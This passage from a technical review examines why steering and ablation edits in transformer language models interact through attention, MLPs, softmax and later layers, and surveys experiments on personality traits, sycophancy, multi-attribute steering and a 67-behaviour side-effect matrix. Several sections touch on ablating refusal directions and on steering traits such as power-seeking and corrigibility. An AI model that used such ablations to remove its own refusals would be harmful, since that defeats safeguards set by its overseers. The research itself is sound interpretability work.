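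Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for ordinary attention heads in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. A common way to estimate a head's direct contribution to a token's score treats the divisor in the final normalization layer as a constant. In GPT-2 small, the estimate's average error was 49% of the true effect's size. They then replaced the divisors with constants, one normalization layer at a time, while training the model a little further, and the error fell to zero. Removing normalization from GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, raised its prediction loss by only about 0.03, so models of this kind can predict almost as well without it. However, removing it did little to improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of an activation patch. This suggests that those estimates are inaccurate mostly because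 of nonlinearity in attention and the MLPs.

### Attention

From the normalized activation u at the current position, an attention head computes a query q = W_Q u. From each position j that it can see, it computes a key kⱼ = W_K uⱼ and a value vⱼ = W_V uⱼ. It then scores the positions, turns the scores into weights and averages the values:

sⱼ = qᵀkⱼ/√d_h

p = softmax(s)

o = Σ pⱼvⱼ

where d_h is the dimension of the head. Edits can mix in the score, in the weights and in the average.

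The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the query and linear in the key but multiplies the two together. If one edit adds a to the query and another adds b to the key, then

(q + a)ᵀ(k + b) = qᵀk + aᵀk + qᵀb + aᵀb

The last term appears only when both edits are present. Suppose a head's score is the first entry of the activation at the query position times the second entry of the activation at the key position. If these entries start at 1 and 2, the score is 2. Adding 3 to the first entry raises the score to 8, and adding 1 to the second raises it to 3. Making both edits raises it to 12, whereas adding their separate effects would give 9. The interaction is therefore 3, even though the edits are orthogonal and made at different token positions.

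For edits x and y made directly to the activations that the head reads, the cross-term is xᵀW_QᵀW_K y, up to the factor √d_h. It vanishes if the query matrix maps x to zero, the key matrix maps y to zero, or the resulting query and key vectors are orthogonal. Whether x and y are orthogonal in the stream does not determine whether it vanishes. A single steering vector can also interact with itself. If a researcher adds αv at every position, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues do throughout the prompt, v changes both queries and keys, and the score gains a term proportional to α².

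An attention score has many possible cross-terms. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that the score can depend on every pairing of a feature at the query position with a feature at the key position. With 20 active features at each position, there are 400 such products. Perhaps only a few matter in practice. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which breaks activations into learned features, gives an example text where one pair interacts much more strongly than any other.

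Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found similarly specific pairings in weights rather than activations. They divided the weight matrices of a small language model into subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. One query subcomponent responds to some forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and it interacts with two key subcomponents. The query subcomponent and one of these key subcomponents together detect "it" followed by such a verb, so editing either would change what the other can do.

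Softmax then makes the positions compete, because the weights must add up to 1. Suppose a head sees three positions with equal scores:

| Edit | Weight on position 1 | Weight on position 2 | Weight on position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Raise score 1 by 2 | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| Raise score 2 by 2 | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| Raise both by 2 | 47% | 47% | 6% |

Neither edit changed the score of position 3, but its weight fell every time. The first edit lowers that weight by 23 percentage points, and adding the second lowers it by only 4 more. The second edit lowers the weight of position 1 by 23 points on its own, but by 32 points when the first edit is already in place.

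The weights then multiply the values, which gives edits another way to interact. Suppose every value starts at 0 and B's edit raises the value at position 1 to 1. B's edit alone raises the head's output to 0.33. A's edit raises score 1 by 2, which alone doesn't change the output because the average of zeros is zero whatever the weights. With both edits, the output is 0.79.

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, gives the exact derivative of a head's output with respect to the normalized activation at an earlier position:

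∂o/∂uⱼ = pⱼW_V + pⱼ(vⱼ − o)(W_Kᵀq)ᵀ/√d_h

The first term is the effect through the value, and the second is the effect through the key, which shifts attention towards or away from position j. Both are proportional to pⱼ, so a small edit at a position that receives little attention has little effect on the output. The second term is also small when the head attends almost entirely to position j, because its output o is then already close to vⱼ. Large edits can still have large effects in both cases, since a large enough change in the score can make the head attend to a position that previously received little attention.

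### MLPs

In a plain MLP, each neuron computes a weighted sum of all the entries of its normalized input, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU. In the previous section, the neuron ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5) stayed off after either edit alone but turned on when both were applied. The edits interacted even though they were orthogonal, because the neuron's weight vector, (1, 1), has a nonzero dot product with each edit.

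Many current models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums:

output = SiLU(wᵀu) × (zᵀu)

SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and w and z are learned vectors. Suppose w reads the first entry and z reads the second, and u = (0, 1). The output is 0, because SiLU(0) = 0. Raising only the first entry to 2 gives 1.76. Raising only the second entry to 3 leaves the output at 0, because the gate is still 0. Making both changes gives 5.28, so the interaction is 5.28 − 1.76 = 3.52, twice the effect of changing the first entry alone.

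For two small edits a and b to the neuron's input, Khemais's second derivative of the gated MLP shows where the interaction comes from. Each neuron contributes

SiLU″(wᵀu) (wᵀa)(wᵀb)(zᵀu) + SiLU′(wᵀu) [(wᵀa)(zᵀb) + (wᵀb)(zᵀa)]

The first part arises when both edits change the gate's input where SiLU is curved. The second arises when one edit changes the gate's input and the other changes the sum that the gate multiplies, and it remains even where SiLU is almost a straight line. Every term contains one factor from each edit, so a neuron that responds to only one edit adds nothing to the interaction. It may still contribute to a cross-effect, because its output can point in any direction.

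Whether edits interact in an MLP therefore depends on how many neurons they share. Bushnaq and colleagues give a reason to expect limited sharing. If the same MLP contains a lookup for the Eiffel Tower's location and a procedure for adding months of the year, interactions between the two could produce wrong answers, so training should discourage them.

They checked this roughly on their decomposed model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters. To score two subcomponents that feed an MLP's neurons, they multiplied two overlaps: how far the subcomponents connect to the same neurons, and how far they are active and important on the same tokens. A subcomponent's score with itself is 1. If two subcomponents each connect to two neurons with equal weight and share one, the first overlap is 0.5. If the second subcomponent is active on a tenth of the tokens where the first is active, and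 equally strongly, the second overlap is 0.1 and the score is 0.05.

In the first layer, most scores were far below 1. Many of the large scores were between subcomponents of the same larger component, or involved a small set of subcomponents that interact with almost everything. The second layer had many more strong interactions, which the researchers suspect may be because that layer was decomposed poorly. They call the measure crude and say it does not show how much any interaction changes the model's output.

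This is also hard to apply to edits, because the argument about training and half of the measure concern which subcomponents are active together on ordinary text, while steering can activate two that rarely are. If those two share neurons, they may interact strongly even though their score is close to zero, and training would have done little to prevent it.

### The final softmax

The softmax over the vocabulary works like the one in attention, with tokens in place of positions. Raising one token's score lowers the probability of every other token but leaves the odds between any two of the others unchanged. A cross-effect measured in probabilities can therefore come entirely from the softmax's normalization.

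Competition can also reverse a cross-effect as steering gets stronger. Suppose steering with strength α raises the score of each token y by αm_y. Then

dp_y/dα = p_y(m_y − m̄)

where m̄ is the average of m over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its own m is above the average. But the average keeps rising, because probability moves to the tokens with the largest m, and it eventually overtakes all but the highest. Take a target token with m = 2, a related token with m = 1 and an ordinary token with m = 0, starting from scores of 0, 1 and 3:

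| Strength α | Target | Related | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 11% | 84% |
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| 2 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 3 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 1% |

The cross-effect on the related token is about +10 points at strengths 1 and 2, zero at strength 3, and −7 points at strength 4. A researcher who tested only strength 3 would conclude that the edit does not affect this token.

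Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this rise and fall in a simplified model with a linear output layer, perfect training and concepts made up of separate sets of tokens. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. In experiments on eleven language models, they saw the same rise and fall for tokens related to the steered concept, while a few tokens came to dominate at high strengths. The models' average prediction loss on a million tokens of web text grew roughly as the square of α near zero and levelled off at high strengths. The levelling off fits their theorem that very strong steering makes the output independent of the prompt.

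### From layer to layer

If a researcher adds αv to an activation h, the final vector is h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is everything the later layers add. If 18 layers remain, the edit can pass through or bypass each of their 36 attention and MLP sublayers, which gives 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) possible routes to the output. Each sublayer responds to both the edit and the earlier sublayers' responses to it.

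Ablations at different depths can interact even if every layer is linear. Suppose the residual stream has value 2, an attention head adds 1, and the MLP then adds twice its input. The output is 3 + 6 = 9. Without the head it is 2 + 4 = 6, without the MLP it is 3, and without either it is 2. The separate effects are −3 and −6, so adding them would predict an output of 0 when both are ablated. The actual output is 2, so the interaction is 2. It arises because the MLP adds only 4 once the head is ablated, rather than 6, so ablating the MLP then removes less. Edits that add fixed vectors would not interact in this network.

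Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses this case for a real block. The ablations are in weight space: they remove directions from the matrix through which a component writes to the stream. For a single component this has the same effect as removing the directions from its output during the run. Let r be the stream after attention, g(r) what the MLP adds (including the normalization in front of it), and η the part of the head's output that the ablation removes. A simple additive account assumes that the MLP still writes g(r). In fact its output changes by

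g(r − η) − g(r) = −Jη − R, with ‖R‖ ≤ Λ‖η‖²

where J is the Jacobian of g at r and Λ is an upper bound on its second derivatives between r and r − η. If only the MLP is ablated, η is zero and the additive account is exact, because an MLP cannot change its own input. If the head is ablated, it generally is not.

Khemais uses "interaction" for the part of this change that remains when the MLP is ablated. This is not the four-run interaction defined earlier, because most of it can be the ordinary linear response −Jη. The four-run interaction, measured at the end of the block, is the part that the MLP's ablation removes, with its sign reversed. In the example above, ablating the head changes the MLP's output by −2, and ablating the MLP removes all of that change, so the interaction is 2. To extend the result to the model's answer, the theorem also assumes that the block is the last one and that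 the answer depends linearly on the block's output, with no final normalization.

Khemais tested the theory on five small transformers, each with four layers and 64-dimensional activations. Their task was to look up the value that goes with a key. A marker showed whether the displayed token was the key itself or had to be decoded first. Across 39 sets of ablated components, the larger the gap between the additive account's predicted scores and the real ones, the less often the account predicted the model's answers (a rank correlation of −0.83). A cutoff that had separated good predictions from bad ones on the first 14 sets failed on the rest.

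In one network, removing a single attention head made the model decode tokens it should have read literally on 93% of the test inputs with the first marker. Removing both that head and the MLP in its block caused the opposite error. On 98% of the inputs with the second marker, the model read tokens literally when it should have decoded them, and it answered almost all of the inputs with the first marker correctly. Removing the MLP therefore did not simply add to the damage from removing the head.

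The companion paper on cross-layer interaction extends the analysis to components in different layers. It splits the additive account's error exactly into one term for each affected layer plus a remainder. For two layers, the remainder is the four-run interaction in the log-odds of one answer over another, with all the ablations in a layer counted as one edit. As in the previous section, this interaction equals an averaged second derivative, but that equality does not limit its size.

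On the same small networks, Khemais measured 18 sets of ablations that spanned two or more layers, using 80 pairs of inputs for each. The median size of the cross-layer remainder was 0.59 in log-odds, compared with 0.31 for the sum of the single-layer terms. The median total error was 0.30, so the remainder and the single-layer sum often partly cancelled. Studying each layer's ablations separately would therefore give a poor idea of their joint effect.

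Khemais then tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model trained on ordinary language, on working out from a sentence which of two people had received an item. For each of five pairs of names, a search found up to six heads and MLPs that carried the answer. In three cases these included both a head and an MLP, and Khemais set the outputs of one of each to zero, separately and together. The head and the MLP were in different layers each time, and the interaction was 7%, 12% and 33% of the sum of the sizes of the two separate effects. Three cases in one model are too few to show what is typical, but they show that cross-layer interactions are not limited to tiny purpose-built networks.

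One can compute an upper limit on each layer's response from its weights and multiply these to get a limit on how far an edit will spread through the whole network, but the result is so loose that it tells us almost nothing. For one attention head, a limit computed from the weights alone was typically about 170,000 times the measured response. Later weight matrices can amplify a change, while normalization shrinks it when the residual stream vector has a large norm. Khemais also argues that the signs of two ablations' separate effects do not in general determine the sign of their interaction, because the interaction depends on how the earlier change reaches the later component.

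### From token to token

An edit to the prompt's activations can affect later tokens in two ways. Later positions attend to the keys and values at the edited positions. The edit can also change which token the model picks, and since that token becomes part of the next input, the model then computes all its later activations from a different text. This can change the activations along any direction, including those the edit was supposed to leave alone.

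If an edit has a 2% chance of changing each token, independently of the others, the chance that 100 tokens all stay the same is only 13%. Researchers can prevent these changes by scoring the edited and unedited models on the same fixed text, but then they miss side effects that appear only when the model writes freely.

An edit's effects may also not be visible in generated text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a concept's probability can change while its tokens remain too unlikely to show up in samples. In some of their experiments, punctuation became the most likely next token over a range of steering strengths and the text degenerated, so the steered concept appeared less often than their theory predicted. A behaviour can also disappear because the text is shorter. A model steered to be concise may leave out the explanation that would have shown its expertise.

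## Experiments with directions made orthogonal

If overlap between steering directions caused the cross-effects between behaviours, removing the overlap should remove the cross-effects. Several research groups have tested this by using various methods to make overlapping directions orthogonal, then measuring the behaviours again.

### Personality traits

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, ran the most direct test, using the Big Five personality traits from psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, they computed a direction from texts labelled high or low on it. They steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B towards and away from each trait while the models answered questions from a personality questionnaire. GPT-4o mini rated the answers on all five traits from 1 to 5. A direction's effect on a trait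 is that trait's rating when steering towards the direction minus its rating when steering away from it.

The original directions overlapped substantially. The researchers compared them with five altered sets and kept everything else the same. Two of the methods make directions orthogonal in different ways. Gram–Schmidt goes through the traits in order and subtracts from each direction its components along the earlier ones. Löwdin's symmetric method adjusts all the directions at once and finds the orthonormal set closest to the originals. Given (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), Gram–Schmidt keeps the first and changes the second to (0, 1). Löwdin's method rotates each by about 18°, to (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95).

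A third method, a variant of Löwdin's, was meant to be gentler but also produced exactly orthogonal directions. The last two methods changed only pairs of directions with a cosine above 0.5 and left cosines of up to 0.47 and 0.53, respectively.

The table compares the original directions with those from Löwdin's method, which had cosines below 10⁻⁸. The first number in each cell is the size of the intended effect, and the second is the largest effect on any other trait.

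| Steered trait | Llama, original | Llama, orthogonal | Ministral, original | Ministral, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1, −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9, −3.0 (neuroticism) | 3.3, 3.3 (agreeableness) | 3.1, 2.8 (agreeableness) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9, −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9, 2.6 (agreeableness) | 2.2, −2.0 (neuroticism) | 2.4, 2.0 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0, −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0, −2.5 (neuroticism) | 3.1, 3.3 (agreeableness) | 3.3, 3.0 (agreeableness) |
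| Agreeableness | 3.3, 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7, −3.1 (neuroticism) | 2.7, −3.3 (neuroticism) | 2.8, −2.3 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1, −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2, −3.1 (agreeableness) | 0.7, −1.2 (extraversion) | 0.1, −1.1 (extraversion) |

Making the directions orthogonal made little difference. Averaged over the five traits, the largest unintended effect fell from 3.1 to 2.9 in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral, while the intended effect barely changed. The decimals in the results suggest that each is an average over only eight to ten answers, so many of the differences between individual results could be noise.

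In the full results for Llama, the 20 unintended effects had an average size of 2.2 with Löwdin's directions, 2.3 with the partial method, which left cosines of up to 0.53, and 1.6 with Gram–Schmidt. Löwdin's average was therefore closer to that of the partial method, whose directions overlapped, than to that of Gram–Schmidt, whose directions were also exactly orthogonal. Gram–Schmidt also reversed some directions, so that steering "towards" conscientiousness lowered it by 3.0. The researchers attribute the damage to the order in which the method treats the traits. A simpler explanation for the reversals is that standard routines for this calculation can return a vector with its sign flipped.

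The text was also less fluent with the altered directions. For openness, fluency fell from 5.0 to 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to 2.8 when steering down. Extraversion had the largest drop, from 4.9 to 3.8 when steering up, and fell from 4.3 to 3.6 when steering down. Bhandari and colleagues think that the shared components they removed help the model write fluently. But the scores for the original directions come from an earlier paper by the same group, and openness lost just as much fluency under the partial methods, so it's unclear how much of the loss is due to orthogonality.

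Cross-effects are sometimes smaller. *PERSONA* (2026) used trait vectors that were only approximately orthogonal, but steering towards nervousness changed carelessness, a correlated trait, 18% as much as it changed nervousness.

### Other explanations for the remaining effects

The five traits may go together in language or in the judge's ratings. An answer that sounds curious and open may also sound friendly, and a judge biased toward an answer may rate it higher on every desirable trait. Of the 20 unintended effects of Löwdin's directions in Llama, 18 fit this pattern: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness rose and fell together, and neuroticism moved the other way. Bhandari and colleagues interpret such results as movement along a broad social axis inside the model. A judge's overall bias for or against an answer would produce the same pattern, and the study had no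 human ratings for comparison.

The experiment in *Behavioral Couplings* avoids this problem by pairing unrelated behaviours. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictional characters, such as one that loves both owls and acacia trees. Steering the trained model towards owls made it name the acacia as its favourite tree in up to 60% of answers, at the best combination of layer and strength. The figures for the other two characters were 90% and 70%. The cross-effect survived when the researchers removed the second behaviour's direction from the steering vector, with the three figures becoming 70%, 80% and 60%. These rates seem to rest on ten answers each, so the changes mean little. Steering a model that had not seen the documents never produced the second behaviour, a difference that neither ordinary language nor the judge can explain.

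An orthogonalised vector may also still point partly along the other behaviour's sensitivity direction, which need not resemble that behaviour's steering direction. Making directions orthogonal can also create a cross-effect. In the earlier example of linear mixing, the edits (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) had no cross-effects, but Löwdin's method would turn them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which had cross-effects.

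Neither study computed sensitivity directions, so we can't tell how much of the remaining effect those directions explain. If they explain most of it, the personality results would show only that the researchers removed the wrong overlap, not that the model's representations of the traits are entangled.

Removing overlap one direction at a time can also miss overlap with a group of directions. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares vectors that change how a model describes its own attitude to risk with vectors that change its actual choices. Two behavioural vectors kept 97% and 92% of their effect on behaviour after the researchers removed the self-report directions from them. But one self-report vector, which kept 72% of its effect on average when the researchers removed the other groups of self-report directions one at a time,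 lost most of it when they removed all the groups together. These results show that a vector can keep its intended effect without the other behaviour's directions, but they don't show whether it also changes the other behaviour.

### Refusal and representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues measured cross-effects inside the network, so they didn't need a judge. They took the difference-in-means direction v between harmful and harmless requests, which affects whether a model refuses, and used gradient descent to find a second direction r that also affects refusal and is orthogonal to v. On 128 harmful requests, they ablated one direction throughout the network and measured the cosine between the other direction and the last token's activation at each layer. Ablating either direction lowered the cosine for the other in the later layers.

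The cosine is not a pure measure of how much of r the activation contains, because it also depends on the activation's length:

cos(h, r) = rᵀh / ‖h‖

Because v is orthogonal to r, ablating v leaves rᵀh unchanged at that layer. It also shortens h, which raises the cosine between h and r, just as normalization enlarges the remaining coordinates after an ablation. The shortening alone therefore can't explain why the cosine fell. Either the later layers added less along r, or they made the activation longer in other directions. Measuring rᵀh would show which happened, since the cosine alone can't distinguish them.

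To capture what orthogonality misses, Wollschläger and colleagues define representational independence. Two directions r and v are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer l in the set,

cos(h_l, r) = cos(h_l without v, r)

cos(h_l, v) = cos(h_l without r, v)

Here "h_l without v" is the activation at layer l when v has been ablated at that layer and all earlier ones. The definition therefore includes all of the ablation's effects through the intervening layers, even nonlinear ones.

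To find such directions, the researchers added a penalty to the objective that gradient descent minimises. It is the average over layers of

[cos(h_l, r) − cos(h_l without v, r)]² + [cos(h_l, v) − cos(h_l without r, v)]²

Suppose that at one layer, ablating v lowers r's cosine from 0.30 to 0.20, and ablating r lowers v's cosine by 0.05. That layer adds 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.0125 to the penalty. The researchers multiplied the penalty by 200, so that even small changes were penalized heavily, and applied it only to the first 90% of layers, because closer to the output it constrained the model too much. Gradient descent changes only r, not the model's weights, until it finds a direction that still affects refusal but has a small penalty.

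In Gemma 2 2B, the resulting direction and v barely affected each other's cosines. The researchers then found several more directions, each independent of v and of those already found. The search results varied considerably between runs, so they trained several candidates for each direction.

Representational independence does not require orthogonality, and the two can conflict. Even in a network whose later layers do nothing, ablating one of two orthogonal directions shortens the activation and so raises the activation's cosine with the other direction, which violates the definition of representational independence. A slight overlap between the directions can cancel this increase. If h has a cosine of 0.6 with v and 0.3 with r, and the cosine between v and r is 0.1, then ablating v leaves r's cosine with the activation at (0.3 − 0.06)/0.8 = 0.3.

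The definition covers only ablation, so directions that satisfy it may still affect each other under steering. It also does not cover how later layers use the two directions together, so two edits can interact in their effect on behaviour even if neither changes how strongly the other direction is present, as in the earlier example where the score was h₁h₂.

### Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence

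A chatbot should not abandon a correct answer just because the user objects, but it should correct a wrong answer when the user supplies evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) call abandoning the correct answer unsupported yielding and correcting the wrong one rational updating. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, they tested whether steering can reduce unsupported yielding without also reducing rational updating.

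The direction for yielding was the average change in the activation after adding a message with pressure, and the direction for updating was the average change after adding a message with evidence. Across four models and four sets of questions, the cosine between the two directions was always positive, ranging from 0.40 to 0.84 when averaged over layers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, 32 to 45 of the 50 MLP neurons that contributed most to yielding were also among the 50 that contributed most to updating. Steering away from yielding is therefore likely to reduce updating too.

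The researchers then subtracted from each direction its projection onto the other. This makes each new direction orthogonal to the other behaviour's original direction, but not to the other new direction. If the original unit vectors have a cosine of c, the new vectors have a cosine of −c. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) become (0.64, −0.48) and (0, 0.8), which changes the cosine from 0.6 to −0.6. An edit along only one new direction is therefore orthogonal to the other behaviour's original direction, but edits along both new directions still overlap.

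Ma and colleagues tried 36 settings on TruthfulQA, combining four models, three places to steer (the residual stream, attention heads or MLP neurons) and three objectives (yielding, updating or both). They called a setting selective if yielding did not increase and updating improved for both forms of evidence, a reference note and the user's own claim.

| Model | Selective settings, original directions | Selective settings, orthogonalised |
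|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The number of selective settings rose from 5 with the original directions to 10 with the orthogonalised ones, but this is weak evidence that orthogonality reduced interference. The test had only 120 questions, split between those the model first got right and those it got wrong. In seven of the ten selective settings with orthogonalised directions, at least one of the two improvements in updating amounted to a single question. When the researchers steered for both behaviours at once, 1 of 12 settings was selective with each set of directions. Gemma's best result came from an original direction, which reduced yielding by 10.3 percentage points and raised the two measures of updating by 6.2 and 9.9 points.

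### Steering several traits at once

Orthogonality can also help to choose the strengths of several edits when their directions overlap. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) set each trait to a target value instead of adding a fixed amount. If the directions overlap, setting the second trait partly undoes the first. To avoid this, they convert the activation to coordinates in which every trait has its own axis, set the values there, and convert back. The trait directions are orthogonal only in the new coordinates. In the original activation space, changing one trait's coordinate still moves the activation along that trait's original direction, which overlaps with the others.

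The experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and traits such as power-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AIs, whose directions had a cosine of 0.87. Interference was measured as the standard deviation of one trait's score as the strength of the other varied. For strongly overlapping pairs, this averaged 1.51 with ordinary steering and 0.83 with the new method. But setting values without the new coordinates gave 0.98 if the measured trait came first and 0.36 if it came second, an average of 0.67. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from setting values rather than from orthogonality, which mainly made the order of the traits irrelevant.

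Interference also occurred between directions that were almost orthogonal to begin with. The directions for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness had a cosine of only 0.028, yet under ordinary steering, changing the strength of short-sightedness made the wealth-seeking score vary with a standard deviation of 0.57. The standard deviation was only slightly higher, at 0.59, when the strength of corrigibility (accepting correction by humans) was changed, although its direction had a much larger cosine with wealth-seeking, 0.30.

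In another test, Ogasawara and colleagues tried to make the model less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree with the user) while keeping it warm. Steering against sycophancy alone lowered sycophancy from 85 to 46, but also lowered warmth from 61.5 to 26.5. Steering towards warmth at the same time brought warmth back only to 30 with the ordinary method and to 43 with the new one. Steering towards warmth alone left sycophancy almost unchanged, at 84.5, though sycophancy was already high and had little room to rise.

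*ORBIT* also steers several traits at once, but does not make their directions orthogonal. It gives each trait a plane, spanned by its difference-in-means direction and one further direction, and computes an orthonormal basis for the subspace that all the planes span together. It then splits each activation into a part inside this subspace and a part orthogonal to it. It rotates the first part towards the traits that the activation currently points away from, with more weight on those it points away from most, and leaves the second part unchanged.

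Suppose the trait directions are the first two axes and the activation is (−3, −4, 12), ignoring the other directions. The activation points against the two traits by 3 and 4, so the target direction is (3, 4) divided by its length, or (0.6, 0.8). The edit turns the part inside the trait subspace to this direction and keeps its length of 5, so the activation becomes (3, 4, 12). The activation's total length is still 13, so the edit does not change how normalization scales the other coordinates, although later layers can still mix the traits.

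On pairs of personality traits in Llama-3.2-3B, a judge's average score for the targeted traits was 1.8 out of 10 without steering, 2.5 with ordinary steering and 4.0 with ORBIT. But an additional comparison suggests that orthogonality between the traits' edits was not what helped. The researchers rotated the activation for one trait at a time and kept only the part of each later change that was perpendicular to the previous trait's plane:

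| Traits steered in Llama-3.2-3B | No steering | Perpendicular changes | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, sycophancy | 6.8, 1.9 | 7.3 to 7.6, 2.0 | 8.8, 3.4 |
| Concise, expert | 5.8, 7.5 | 5.9 to 6.1, 7.4 | 6.4, 7.7 |

The orthogonal edits raised one trait slightly and barely changed the other. The researchers credit ORBIT's better results to the joint subspace, but ORBIT can also add a push along the trait planes after the rotation, and this push seems to matter more. In tests on pairs of traits in Qwen-2.5-7B, the average score was 2.13 without steering, 2.43 with the rotation alone and 3.51 with both.

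These scores cover only the traits the researchers were trying to change. Accuracy on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning mostly changed by no more than 3 percentage points, but these tests would not show whether a model steered to be empathetic and funny had also become less honest.

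## Side effects across many behaviours, and whether overlap predicts them

The experiments so far measured only a few behaviours each, so they can't show how common cross-effects are or how well the overlap between two edits predicts them. Ong and colleagues studied both questions by steering one behaviour at a time and scoring 67 behaviours after every edit.

### A matrix of 67 behaviours

The 67 behaviours range from general habits, such as showing initiative or giving minimal answers, to specific ones in coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. For each behaviour, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from about 50 pairs of prompts in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered with a direction only if it reliably changed the behaviour it was computed for, which left 52 directions in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. The other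 behaviours stayed in the study as possible side effects.

The researchers used 96 prompts from six settings, including vague requests, broken code, angry customers and borderline-harmful questions, because a single kind of prompt doesn't give every behaviour a chance to appear. A request for a poem, for example, would show little about how strictly a model refuses. For each direction, they found the range of strengths over which the text stayed coherent, chose five strengths across it and sampled four answers at each. Gemma-4-31B then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. Each steered model produced about 128,000 answers.

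To measure the cross-effect of A's edit on behaviour B, they fitted a straight line for each prompt, relating B's score to the strength of A's edit. They averaged the slopes over the prompts and multiplied by the width of the strength range. If the range runs from −0.05 to 0.05 and the average slope is 2.5, the cross-effect is 0.25 points. They counted a cross-effect as real only if the slopes were consistent enough across prompts, after correcting for testing thousands of pairs. Cross-effect matrices computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed well, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

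Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs had a significant cross-effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model show more initiative. In a small check, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. So the side effects come from the particular directions that researchers choose for steering, not merely from disturbing the activation.

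Many of these side effects follow a single pattern, which explains about 64% of the variance in each matrix. In this pattern, each steered behaviour has one number, each measured behaviour has another, and the cross-effect is their product. Steering that follows the pattern makes answers either more elaborate, with more initiative and more examples, or more terse. The participation ratio of the matrix was between 4.6 and 4.9, and shuffling the entries raised it to between 23 and 26.

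Answer length alone does not explain the pattern. After the researchers removed the part of each score that length could predict, the pattern explained even more of the variance, 71% to 76%. Similar scoring instructions do not explain it either, because the strongest pattern in the scores of unsteered answers explained only about 9% to 10% of the variance. However, in nearly half of the significant cross-effects, most of the effect lay outside the pattern.

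A judge from another model family ranked the answers almost identically. But when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, their ratings agreed well on only four. The matrix is therefore a reliable record of what language models detect in the answers, but a human reader may not notice some of the smaller side effects.

### Why similarity is a poor guide

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among the pairs of behaviours that affected each other significantly in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign like these. Ong and colleagues put 182 of these 187 pairs through a stricter test that required both signs to hold, and 174 passed.

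Because similarity is symmetric, it predicts the same effect in both directions and must get one of the two signs wrong. A linear network, however, can easily produce such a pair. Suppose the later layers multiply the activation by

[[1, 0.5], [−0.5, 1]]

and the two entries of the result are the scores for A and B. Steering along (1, 0) raises A by 1 and lowers B by 0.5. Steering along (0, 1) raises B by 1 and also raises A by 0.5. The cosine between the two edits is zero.

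To measure how much similarity explains, the researchers predicted cross-effects from the cosine between directions, leaving out one behaviour at a time and testing the prediction on it. The cosine explained 6% and 1% of the variance in the two Gemma models and 19% in Qwen. The researchers also tried several variants. The best one for the Gemma models explained 22% and 23%, and it first rescaled the activation space to even out how much ordinary activations vary in different directions. In Qwen, the plain cosine was best. Since the best variant differs between models, one can identify it only after measuring the side effects.

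Asymmetry explains only part of these low figures. A symmetric measure makes the same prediction for both effects in a pair. If the effects are 0.4 and −0.2, the best single prediction is their average, 0.1, which is off by 0.3 each time. Squared and summed over the matrix, these errors make up 35% to 41% of the total squared effect, and some of that is measurement noise. A perfect symmetric measure could therefore explain roughly 60%, far more than 23%. Another reason for the low figures is that the cosine uses B's steering direction in place of its sensitivity direction.

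The cosine also depends on the layer. *ORBIT* reports that the directions for the same two tones can be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another. In a smaller experiment, Ong and colleagues steered each of 26 behaviours at its own layer instead of a shared one, and the cosine explained none of the variance.

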